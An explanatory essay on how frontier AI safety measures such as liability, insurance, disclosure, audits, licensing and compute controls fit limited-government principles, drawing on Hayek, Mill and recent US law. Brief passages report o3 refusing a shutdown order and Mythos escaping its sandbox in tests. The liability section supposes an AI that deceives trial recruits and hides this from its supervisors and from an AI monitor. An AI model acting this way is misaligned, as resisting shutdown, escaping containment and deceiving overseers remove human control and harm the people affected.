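# Which Frontier AI Safety Measures Are Compatible with Limited-Government Principles

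## What do limited-government principles say, and what are AI safety measures for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer biology questions, draft contracts and, with access to a computer, carry out long tasks on their own. Training one takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of developers do it, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI safety measures are the rules, tests and practices that developers and governments use to try to keep these models from doing serious harm. Companies adopt some of these measures voluntarily, while others require laws and officials with the power to enforce them.

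The debate over how much power officials should have is much older than the one over AI safety. People who hold limited-government principles think that state coercion needs a strong justification, should follow general rules known in advance, and be open to challenge in court. In the United States, libertarians hold these principles most strictly, and many conservatives hold them in part.

Even the scope of a frontier AI law is in dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a law might identify those developers by their spending on research and development. Companies track that spending carefully because it is tax-deductible and,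 if anything, overstate it.

### The four safety goals

Misuse by customers is the easiest danger to picture. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but held it back from general release because it was skilled at breaking into software. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in bank leaders to discuss how the model might affect financial stability. Juan Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes heavier regulation but grants in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that models of this kind could let even an amateur launch a large cyberattack, for instance on vote-counting software.

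AI can harm third parties by accident. A company might set an AI agent (a model that acts on computers for its user) to tidy the company's own records, and the agent might wipe those of someone who never bought anything from the developer. The public learns only part of what happens in real cases. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI has not said whether it told European regulators about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Whatever caused that breach, the people who depend on the portal are third parties.

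Keeping AI systems under human control is a different problem from misuse, because the model itself departs from its instructions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank close to President Trump, gives examples in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026). In experiments by the group Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 refused an order to shut down. Mythos escaped its sandbox, a sealed computer environment for testing, and then, without being asked, posted details of the escape on public websites. These were tests, so they are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they do in ordinary use. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also distinguishes this risk from misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Misuse depends on the safeguards around a model, while control depends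 on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

The last goal is to prevent a race in which development outpaces safeguards. A developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose its customers to one that does not, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to go slowly. Dario Amodei has written of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with the phrase but applies it to Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that such a company can pace itself, though one could equally say that its conduct is what the theory of the race predicts.

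### The case for limiting the state

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic statement of when coercion is justified. Society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others; the person's own good is not reason enough. On this view, a law that stops adults from confiding in a chatbot is much harder to justify than one that stops them from using it to attack a hospital.

Another reason for restraint is that governments lack much of the knowledge they would need to plan well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy must put to use knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows of a bargain that will be gone next week. Such facts change daily and lose their value when they are reduced to statistics for a central office. Prices convey this knowledge instead.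 When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing or caring why. Londono applies this argument to technology, noting that thirty years ago no lawmaker or regulator foresaw the online shops and small businesses that the internet would support, and that heavy rules written then would have stifled uses nobody had yet imagined.

Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge. He granted that a body of suitably chosen experts may be best placed to hold it, although choosing them is difficult. Whether a model could help someone culture a dangerous virus looks like a scientific question of this kind, unlike the question of what millions of users might want from the model. His argument is therefore stronger against an official who decides what AI is for than against one who looks for a stated danger.

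Public choice theory, which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed in the 1960s, treats politicians and regulators as people who respond to budgets, careers and votes much as merchants respond to profit. Industries with a lot at stake will lobby them, and a rule meant to protect the public may end up protecting whoever lobbied hardest. Ball told Wiblin that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator to save jobs rather than to prevent catastrophes, and he pointed to existing laws against AI mental health services. Developers also face suspicion. When Amodei proposed that government test frontier models and block those that pose an unacceptable risk, Tosin Akintola called the plan anticompetitive in Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026).

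If officials have favourites and enemies, a law's form matters as much as its purpose. A general rule binds everyone, and a company can read it before acting and cite it in court afterwards. A case-by-case order lets an official reward a friend or punish a critic, so a law's opponents have most reason to watch how much discretion it gives officials. This worry became concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two free-market critics of AI regulation, objected even on behalf of readers who dislike Anthropic's politics.

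The US Constitution protects both free speech and federalism. Models produce words and code, and Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the state's loosely bounded power to sanction AI companies endangers protected expression. Federalism divides power between Washington and the states so that one government's mistake need not affect everyone, but how it applies to frontier AI is less clear. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country and argued that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones in effect write the rules for all the others. Thierer, a libertarian, wants Congress to displace state laws on frontier models, partly on grounds that fit Hayek's exception for experts, since federal officials have technical expertise and secret intelligence that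 state officials lack.

### Where these principles make room for law

These principles still leave room for some law. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties to it ignore that cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model will earn its developer $1 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $5 billion, but a developer that bears none of it will release the model and come out $1 billion ahead. Hayek's price system doesn't reflect this risk, because nobody has to buy the strangers' consent. The damage would also be harm to others, which Mill's principle allows the law to prevent.

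The first three safety goals fit this pattern easily, since an attack on a power plant, a wiped database and a model beyond anyone's control all harm people who never agreed to the risk. In a race, the harm each firm ignores is the pressure it puts on its rivals to cut corners too. A believer in limited government can accept this and still ask whether the danger is real, whether the state would handle it better than anyone else, and how long to wait for proof before acting. Most of the disagreement on the American right is about those questions.

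### Three camps on the right

Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, speaks for libertarians who favour "permissionless innovation". His book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published by the Mercatus Center in 2014, defines the term. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, developers must prove a new technology harmless before they may use it. Thierer would reverse that burden, letting people experiment by default "unless a compelling case can be made" that an invention will bring serious harm to society, and deal with problems as they arise. Courts and ordinary law would punish harmful uses after the fact. He calls this America's "try-first" philosophy, contrasts it with a European habit of "regulate-first", and credits it with American dominance in computing. He adds that paperwork burdens small firms most because they cannot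 afford the lawyers that large firms have.

The transatlantic comparison is only suggestive, because Europe also differs from the United States in its languages, capital markets and the size of its home market, and regulation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Thierer also accepts a role for government. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he observed that defenders of the idea rarely call for abolishing any law or agency, and mostly mean "don't rush to regulate." He told the Manhattan Institute that restrictions should be "a last resort", and gave a new drug as a case where the exception for serious harm might apply. In his 2025 testimony, he invited Congress to give more money and authority to CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the safety of frontier models.

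Much then depends on whether frontier AI is more like a website or a drug. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept much of Thierer's history, including the success of the hands-off approach to the early internet, but argue that his optimism rests on unstated doubts about how capable AI will become. They point out that nobody would defend a free market in nuclear weapons "with a straight face", and that transformative AI might be as important militarily as nuclear fission. They concede that detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, so their disagreement with Thierer is largely about timing.

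Others at Cato and at Reason, a libertarian magazine, agree with Thierer but differ in emphasis. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, asks for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". His colleague Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, prefers solutions that balance risks "without shutting down innovation". Akintola objects more bluntly that Amodei's plan would make government "the ultimate arbiter of which AI models reach the market."

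Ball belongs to a camp of market-minded writers who accept narrow rules against catastrophe, and he is an awkward case for Winter and Bullock. He put the chance of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, at 80 to 90 per cent within twenty years, and still advised waiting. He told Wiblin that early regulation locks a society into its first guess about a technology whose form nobody yet knows. "You can do small things now," he said, such as transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and private auditors under government charter. He opposed a broad California safety bill in 2024, then supported a narrower successor in 2025 after new models had impressed him. He also allowed that markets, insurance and lawsuits may not deal efficiently with very unlikely but very large disasters, which is the most serious form of the externality argument. Ball was then at the Foundation for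 American Innovation, whose headline, "No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch", describes the camp well. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his later views are those of a developer's employee.

Conservatives who want firmer control of AI start from different premises. Thayer criticises libertarians whose answer is "Trust the market, full stop." He holds that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect the family, wages and national security, and he warns that AI endangers national security, children and democratic debate. Even so, he asks only for clear rules on transparency, accountability and fair access. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, describes a wider group of "Skeptics", many of them religious or populist, and names Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron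 DeSantis and Spencer Cox among those who have voiced its concerns. The Skeptics tend to propose limits on children's use of chatbots and on the building of data centres. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026), who attended the event, reports that the activist Joe Allen told a hard-right crowd that data centres were breeding "algorithmic immigrants". A few days later, Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had both appeared at a Washington summit on the dangers of AI. Ball had guessed in 2025 that the movement to pause AI might find a home on the populist right.

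A "conservative" objection to a safety measure is therefore often not libertarian, and may be the opposite. Ball sees a law that shields workers from AI as a symptom of capture, whereas a populist may see protecting workers as the reason to have a regulator. Londono fears what the state will do to speech, while Thayer fears companies that impose an ideology through their terms of service. Thierer wants Congress to override the states on frontier models, while two of the politicians on Nicastro's list are governors. When the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn drafted an AI bill with Trump's name in its title, Thierer attacked it, and so did the free-market Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. The Alliance also faulted the White House for offering small businesses grants to adopt AI, arguing that "neither should Congress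 interfere in market processes to incentivize its adoption."

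## How can one tell how much discretion a safety measure gives the state?

People on the right want different things from AI law, so a reader learns little about a bill when one of them calls it light-touch. It is more useful to ask how much the bill leaves to an official's judgment. Hayek gave this idea its best-known modern form.

### General rules and particular commands

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) contrasted a government that publishes a highway code and puts up signposts with one that orders people where to drive. Under the rule of law, a government does the first, binding itself to "rules fixed and announced beforehand" so that people can foresee how officials will use force and plan around it. An authority that decides how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run cannot work that way, because the right answer changes from month to month and every answer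 favours somebody.

Hayek had an economic and a moral reason for preferring general rules. The economic reason is that people can use their local knowledge only if they can predict what the state will do. The moral reason is that lawmakers who cannot tell whom a rule will help or hurt can hardly take sides. The moral reason is harder to apply to frontier AI, because anyone who drafts a law can name the few companies it will bind. Hayek foresaw such cases and admitted that the distinction between general rules and specific orders blurs as a law's immediate effects on known people come to matter more than its long-run effects. A frontier AI law could be worded generally and still work much like an order to a few firms, so one has to look beyond its wording to who makes decisions under it, and how.

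Hayek did not oppose all regulation. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that the character of government action matters more than its volume. He thought a general health measure, such as a ban on phosphorus matches, should be judged by comparing its costs with its gains, and he warned that people nearly always underestimate the costs, above all the inventions that never happen. He rejected on principle any power to decide who may produce what, in what quantity and at what price, because no general rule can supply those answers. He accepted licences to sell poisons or firearms if anyone who met the conditions could claim one and enforce the claim in an independent court. He also accepted that officials could destroy a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, as long as a court could decide whether they had needed to.

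Hayek's critics think he was too hostile to discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) cites Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, who in 1969 called theories like Hayek's "extravagant" and "absurd". Davis held that modern government needs discretion, that legislation can authorise and structure it, and that it lets officials do justice in individual cases. The philosopher Joseph Raz warned against confusing the rule of law with the rule of good law, and the slave laws of the American South are a standard example of monstrous laws that courts could apply evenly. Some critics also note that judges have wide discretion, in criminal sentencing for instance, but attract much less suspicion, and wonder whether opponents of discretion are really objecting to the welfare state.

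Davis's argument is stronger than Hayek's 1944 position. By 1960, Hayek had already conceded much of it, since the official who destroys the cattle is exercising discretion within a structure. The remaining question is what a good structure looks like, though Raz's point implies that a measure can have one and still be a bad law.

### Six questions

To find out how much discretion a measure gives the state, one can ask:

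1. Does the measure act before harm or after it?
2. Who decides: a court, an insurer, an auditor or an agency?
3. Does the statute contain the standard, or do officials set it case by case?
4. Who carries the burden of proof?
5. Do deadlines and court review limit the decision?
6. What information does the state obtain?

The timing of a safety measure affects discretion because acting before harm occurs requires prediction, which leaves more room for judgment than a record of what happened. But timing alone doesn't determine how much discretion the state has. A speed limit applies before any accident and leaves the police little to decide, while a jury deciding afterwards whether a driver took reasonable care has considerable freedom.

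Who decides matters mainly because it affects what a company can do after a refusal. A developer turned down by one insurer may find another that will cover it, but a developer turned down by a national agency can only go to court.

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, from an open standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Hayek thought one could write a history of the decline of the rule of law by tracing the spread of words like "fair" and "reasonable" through legislation. But precise rules go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and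 update the definition, though they grant that the bill probably used a fixed figure to reassure small firms that it would never cover them. Hayek thought that regulations an agency writes itself, publishes in advance and strictly follows were closer to the rule of law than a vague power granted directly by the legislature.

The burden of proof matters unusually much for frontier models because neither side has much evidence about what a model will do before it is released, so whoever has to prove the case will often lose. Thierer's objection to the precautionary principle is largely about who should bear that burden. Deadlines matter for a similar reason, since an agency that never answers a request for approval has in effect refused it without producing a decision that anyone can challenge.

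Knowledge that officials collect for one purpose can help them act on another, so the question about information matters even though it is easy to overlook. Winter and Bullock separate disclosure to the public from reporting to an agency, and favour both. Reports to an agency can include trade secrets and sensitive test results, and they give officials knowledge that outsiders cannot check.

### How American courts read an agency's powers

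In the United States, courts decide what the standard in a statute means, and in 2024 the Supreme Court changed how they do so. Under *Chevron* (1984), when a federal statute was silent or ambiguous, a court had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the words differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may learn from an agency's experience, but its view does not bind them, and they may no longer treat an ambiguity as a grant of power to the agency.

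Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then sets the boundaries of that power and checks that the agency reasoned its way to its decision, but the agency chooses within those boundaries. "Reasonable", one of the words Hayek blamed for the decline of the rule of law, is therefore among the Court's own examples of lawful delegation. The 1946 Act also requires judges to be lenient about an agency's policy choices and findings of fact. If Congress told an agency to block models that pose an "unreasonable risk", *Loper Bright* would give a developer some help in arguing about what the phrase covers, but very little in arguing that its own model was not too risky.

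The first results fit this reading. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports regulation, examined 91 decisions from the fourteen months after the ruling. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent in earlier studies of cases under *Chevron*. They won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges concluded that Congress had meant to grant discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which judges found the text clear. These samples are small, and a judge who already agrees with an agency may be quicker to find that Congress gave it discretion. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours limited government, replied in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). It welcomes the lower success rate and insists that courts must still define and bound every delegation, but concedes that "determined judges" can manipulate the scope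 of one.

If an agency tried to regulate frontier AI under an old statute, courts might also treat the definition of "frontier AI" as a major question, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A major question is one of such economic or political significance that the agency needs clear authorisation from Congress. State laws are different. Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* that the *Chevron* doctrine concerned federal agencies and federal statutes, so its end had little bearing on SB 1047.

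Court review can also come late. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that an emergency statute did not authorise the president's tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). A government can refund money, but if officials block a model's release and the developer wins its case a year later, nobody may want the model any more.

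### Discretion and burden

The six questions measure how much discretion a law gives officials, but not its burden, meaning the expense, delay and lost choices it imposes on people. A flat ban on training any model with more than a stated amount of compute (computing power) would do well on most of the questions, because an official would only have to measure the compute. Yet it would forbid more than almost any licensing scheme. Hayek's treatment of matches implies that such a ban does not in itself violate the rule of law, so an objection to it has to rest on its burden or on Mill's limits on coercion. The same is true of proposals to outlaw superintelligence, to the extent that their drafters can define it.

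By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, places a light burden on developers. According to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), the order invites them to submit unreleased frontier models for federal assessment up to 30 days before the models go to trusted partners. It rules out mandatory licensing and carries no penalties. But Liu observes that it can be hard to tell how officials make voluntary standards or whether anyone follows them, which leaves much for officials and firms to settle privately. A developer may refuse to take part, which is a real protection, though a weaker one for a company that wants government contracts. Liu recounts how a voluntary 2014 cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 and then spread to private firms through contracts.

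A reporting duty can also require little work from companies. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, Winter and Bullock estimate, would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department once every few months. Officials would still have learned a lot, because the emails would have contained safety test results and details of how each company protected its models from theft.

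### One release under six measures

A hypothetical developer has built a model that is very good at finding software flaws and wants to release it on 1 March. Hospitals could use it to find and fix holes in their systems, and criminals could use it to break in. Anthropic's Mythos was such a model and reportedly found thousands of flaws across major operating systems, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each measure is considered here on its own, in a simple version.

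Under liability, nobody blocks the model's release. If an intruder later uses the model to break into a hospital, the hospital can sue and must show that the developer's carelessness caused its loss. Reasonable care, the standard the jury applies, is as open-ended as any Hayek criticized, but the jury applies it to one case with known facts, and a higher court can correct the decision.

If the law requires insurance, the developer must find cover before 1 March. An insurer asks for test results and then quotes a price or declines, in which case the developer tries another. The only official the developer deals with checks its insurance certificate. However, the government still has to set the minimum amount of cover, and if only two insurers offer it, their refusals have much the same effect as a ban.

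Under a disclosure rule, a developer can release a model regardless of what officials think of it, as long as the developer has published a safety framework describing which dangers it tests for and what it does about them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act roughly follow this pattern. The New York law also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

An audit law, such as Illinois's SB 315, brings in an outside auditor, and how much discretion it creates depends largely on what the auditor must check. An auditor can mostly tell from records whether the developer followed its own framework, but has to use judgment to decide whether the framework is good enough for a model that can break into hospital systems. Winter and Bullock want auditors to assess both. The state exercises its own discretion when it approves auditors, and an official who can remove one from the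 approved list may be able to influence the others without explicit instructions.

Under licensing, a developer has to persuade an agency that its model would help defenders more than attackers. Two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions, and unless the statute sets a deadline, the developer may still be waiting after 1 March. Hayek's condition for licensing poison sellers, that anyone who qualifies has an enforceable claim to a licence, is hard to meet when nobody has agreed how to measure the danger.

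Compute controls apply earliest, before anyone knows whether the model will be good at finding flaws. If they impose a fixed duty above a set number of operations, officials only have to count. If officials instead decide who may buy chips or run a large training job, they are controlling quantities, which Hayek thought no authority could do by rule. The table assumes this second kind of control.

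| Measure | Before or after harm? | Who decides? | Standard | Burden of proof | Deadlines and review | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After | Judge and jury | Reasonable care, case by case | Injured party | Court timetable, appeal | What comes out at trial |
| Compulsory insurance | Before | Insurer | Minimum cover in statute, other terms up to insurer | Developer, to insurer | No official decision to wait for, other insurers available | Proof of cover |
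| Disclosure | Before, plus incident reports after | Developer, or a court if officials sue | List of contents in statute | Officials | Fixed reporting dates, court review | Published documents and incident reports |
| Audits | Before | Approved auditor | Published standard or developer's own framework | Developer, to auditor | Statutory dates, court review of officials' approvals | Auditor's findings |
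| Licensing | Before | Agency | Unreasonable risk, case by case | Developer | Deadline only if the statute has one, court review afterwards | The model and its test results |
| Compute controls | Before training | Agency | Permits, case by case | Developer | Deadline only if the statute has one, court review afterwards | Who has chips and who trains large models |

The table lists the measures roughly from least state discretion to most, but drafting can move any of them. A licence that went to every developer that passed a published test, and took effect automatically if the agency did not respond within 30 days, would leave officials less to decide than an audit law that let them drop auditors at will. Disclosure would move down the table if an agency could demand any document it thought relevant, and so would insurance if officials had to approve the terms of each policy. A compute threshold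 that triggered only a public notice would belong next to disclosure. Even liability could move down if an attorney general could seek heavy penalties for "unsafe" models without identifying anyone the models had hurt.

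## Can liability law alone make developers careful?

Liability leaves officials less to decide than any other measure in the table, so people who distrust official discretion have good reason to ask how much safety it could provide by itself. It also needs no new agency, because tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, already applies to AI developers as it does to everyone else. State judges have made most of that law case by case, though legislatures can change it.

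### How a damages claim works

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers, during testing, ask a new model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose it ruins the computers of a dental clinic that never bought anything from the company.

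The clinic has to prove four things. First, the company owed it a duty of care. This is usually easy to show, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. Second, the company breached that duty, meaning its containment was worse than a reasonable developer's would have been. Third, the breach caused the clinic's loss. Fourth, the loss is of a kind that courts compensate, such as physical injury or property damage. If the clinic proves all four, the company must pay compensatory damages to make good the loss.

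In an AI case, most of the argument would be about breach and causation. A court will ask whether the developer broke a safety statute or ignored the industry's standards, and will treat either as strong evidence of carelessness. Following common practice is not a full defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's operator at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. They conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. A claim can also fail on causation before anyone discusses standards. If a thief uses a model to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

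Under this negligence rule, the clinic loses its case if the company was careful, however much damage the worm did. Under strict liability, the company must pay even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the standard examples of an owner whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand and a person whose dynamite blast throws rubble at a passer-by. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is.

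Weil thinks frontier AI development qualifies as an abnormally dangerous activity, which is subject to strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivably could if models become able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but they note that courts seldom recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous and usually stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. That limit would cover a model that anyone can download, but arguably not a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. Product liability, which is stricter than negligence in some states, might also apply, but the few courts that have considered software have mostly declined to call it a product unless it was part of a physical one.

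### Why many libertarians prefer lawsuits

Thierer's reliance on the courts has a long history in libertarian legal thought. Richard Epstein argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that, as a matter of individual responsibility, people who cause harm should ordinarily pay for it even if they were not careless.

Part of liability law's appeal is that a claim for damages requires an injured plaintiff, who receives the money, whereas an official can open an investigation because a model seems worrying. Tort law is also harder for companies to capture, because cases go to many judges and juries in different states, while a company that wants friendly treatment from an agency knows whom to lobby. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, agree that tort law has this advantage, but add that industries have long lobbied legislatures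 for "tort reform".

Liability also suits people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on advice to California's governor, point out that regulation imposes its costs at the start, so lawmakers must first agree that the danger is large enough to justify them. The costs of liability depend mostly on whether the harm happens, so a sceptic who expects no catastrophe can accept a harsh liability rule for catastrophes.

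Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) adds an argument similar to Hayek's, that developers understand their models better than any agency does. Regulators can make companies adopt precautions that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, and rules give companies little reason to find out. A company that must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was, gains from any new precaution it discovers. Negligence law gives companies less reason to look for new precautions, because juries mostly compare a company's conduct with established practice.

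Some market-minded critics still object that tort law exists to compensate injured people, not to make national policy. A judge's ruling on one developer's duties can change how a whole industry behaves without a vote. These critics would also treat AI like telephone and power networks, whose operators American law has largely held responsible for their own mistakes but seldom for what customers do with the service.

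### When a customer does the harm

The law is least settled where a customer uses a model to hurt somebody. Judges now tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many have publicly warned that hackers or terrorists might use their models. But judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have also protected gun makers even from claims about foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. States differ widely on guns, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could differ as widely on AI. Where a judge lets such a case proceed, a jury decides whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

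This uncertainty can discourage developers from investigating dangers and writing them down, because doing so creates evidence that the dangers were foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require the investigation, count it in the developer's favour, or adopt strict liability for some risks, under which ignorance would no longer help the developer.

OpenAI's current cases depend on these questions. By September 2026 it faced more than fifty consumer-harm suits (Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty were new claims over a shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. The plaintiffs say the company was negligent not to tell police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass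 shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI had banned the account over those conversations, but the shooter opened another. British Columbia, which has also sued, alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to alert police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If the province can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any danger. OpenAI says that Canadian courts should hear the claims.

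In a Florida case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

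If the plaintiffs win, some libertarians may regret it, because a legal duty to warn the police would give companies a reason to read their customers' conversations and report too many of them. The police would then get information without needing a warrant.

### A firm that cannot pay

Even a perfectly run court cannot collect money that a defendant does not have. Suppose a new model carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. The developer therefore bears 1% of the expected harm it creates. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages a court might award.

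Now suppose that six months of extra testing would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of catastrophe. The testing would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. It would also have no financial reason to limit the damage from a catastrophe unless it could keep that damage below $100 billion. Weil argues in Noema, using the example of an AI system that kills a million people, that additional harm doesn't affect a company's finances once it is bankrupt. Some judges would further reduce what the developer owes because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

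### Paying for the near miss

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to charge a developer for the catastrophe it risked. The developer would pay them after a smaller, related accident, while it is still solvent and the courts are still open.

The main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit honestly, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from an AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be split among the participants, giving each an extra $20 million.

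That sum covers the whole risk only if some such accident was certain to happen. If it had a one-in-five chance, the developer could expect to pay only $400 million, so the award has to rise as the accident becomes less likely. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $9.9 billion more than the developer expects to pay under ordinary liability. Dividing that gap by the chance of a smaller accident gives the punitive damages that would close it.

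| Chance of a smaller, related accident | Punitive damages needed | Can a firm with $100 billion pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $19.8 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $49.5 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $99 billion | Barely |
| 1% | $990 billion | No |

If the smaller accident is much less likely than 10%, the firm is judgment-proof again. Weil grants that the scheme works badly where warning shots are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. Nobody has good evidence either way. An AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be able to hide its intentions until then.

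Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the full formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S, as S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA). N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. An unlikely accident makes CT small, which raises the award, as in the table. Weil also suggests that a court could instead add up the harm the system actually did, which would be easier but would lose the adjustment for unlikely accidents.

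EP and EA measure how closely an accident is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the injuries. If the system deceived one group of victims (EP of 1) and an ordinary bug harmed another group with equal losses (EP of 0.2), EA is 0.6, and the first group receives five times as much as the second.

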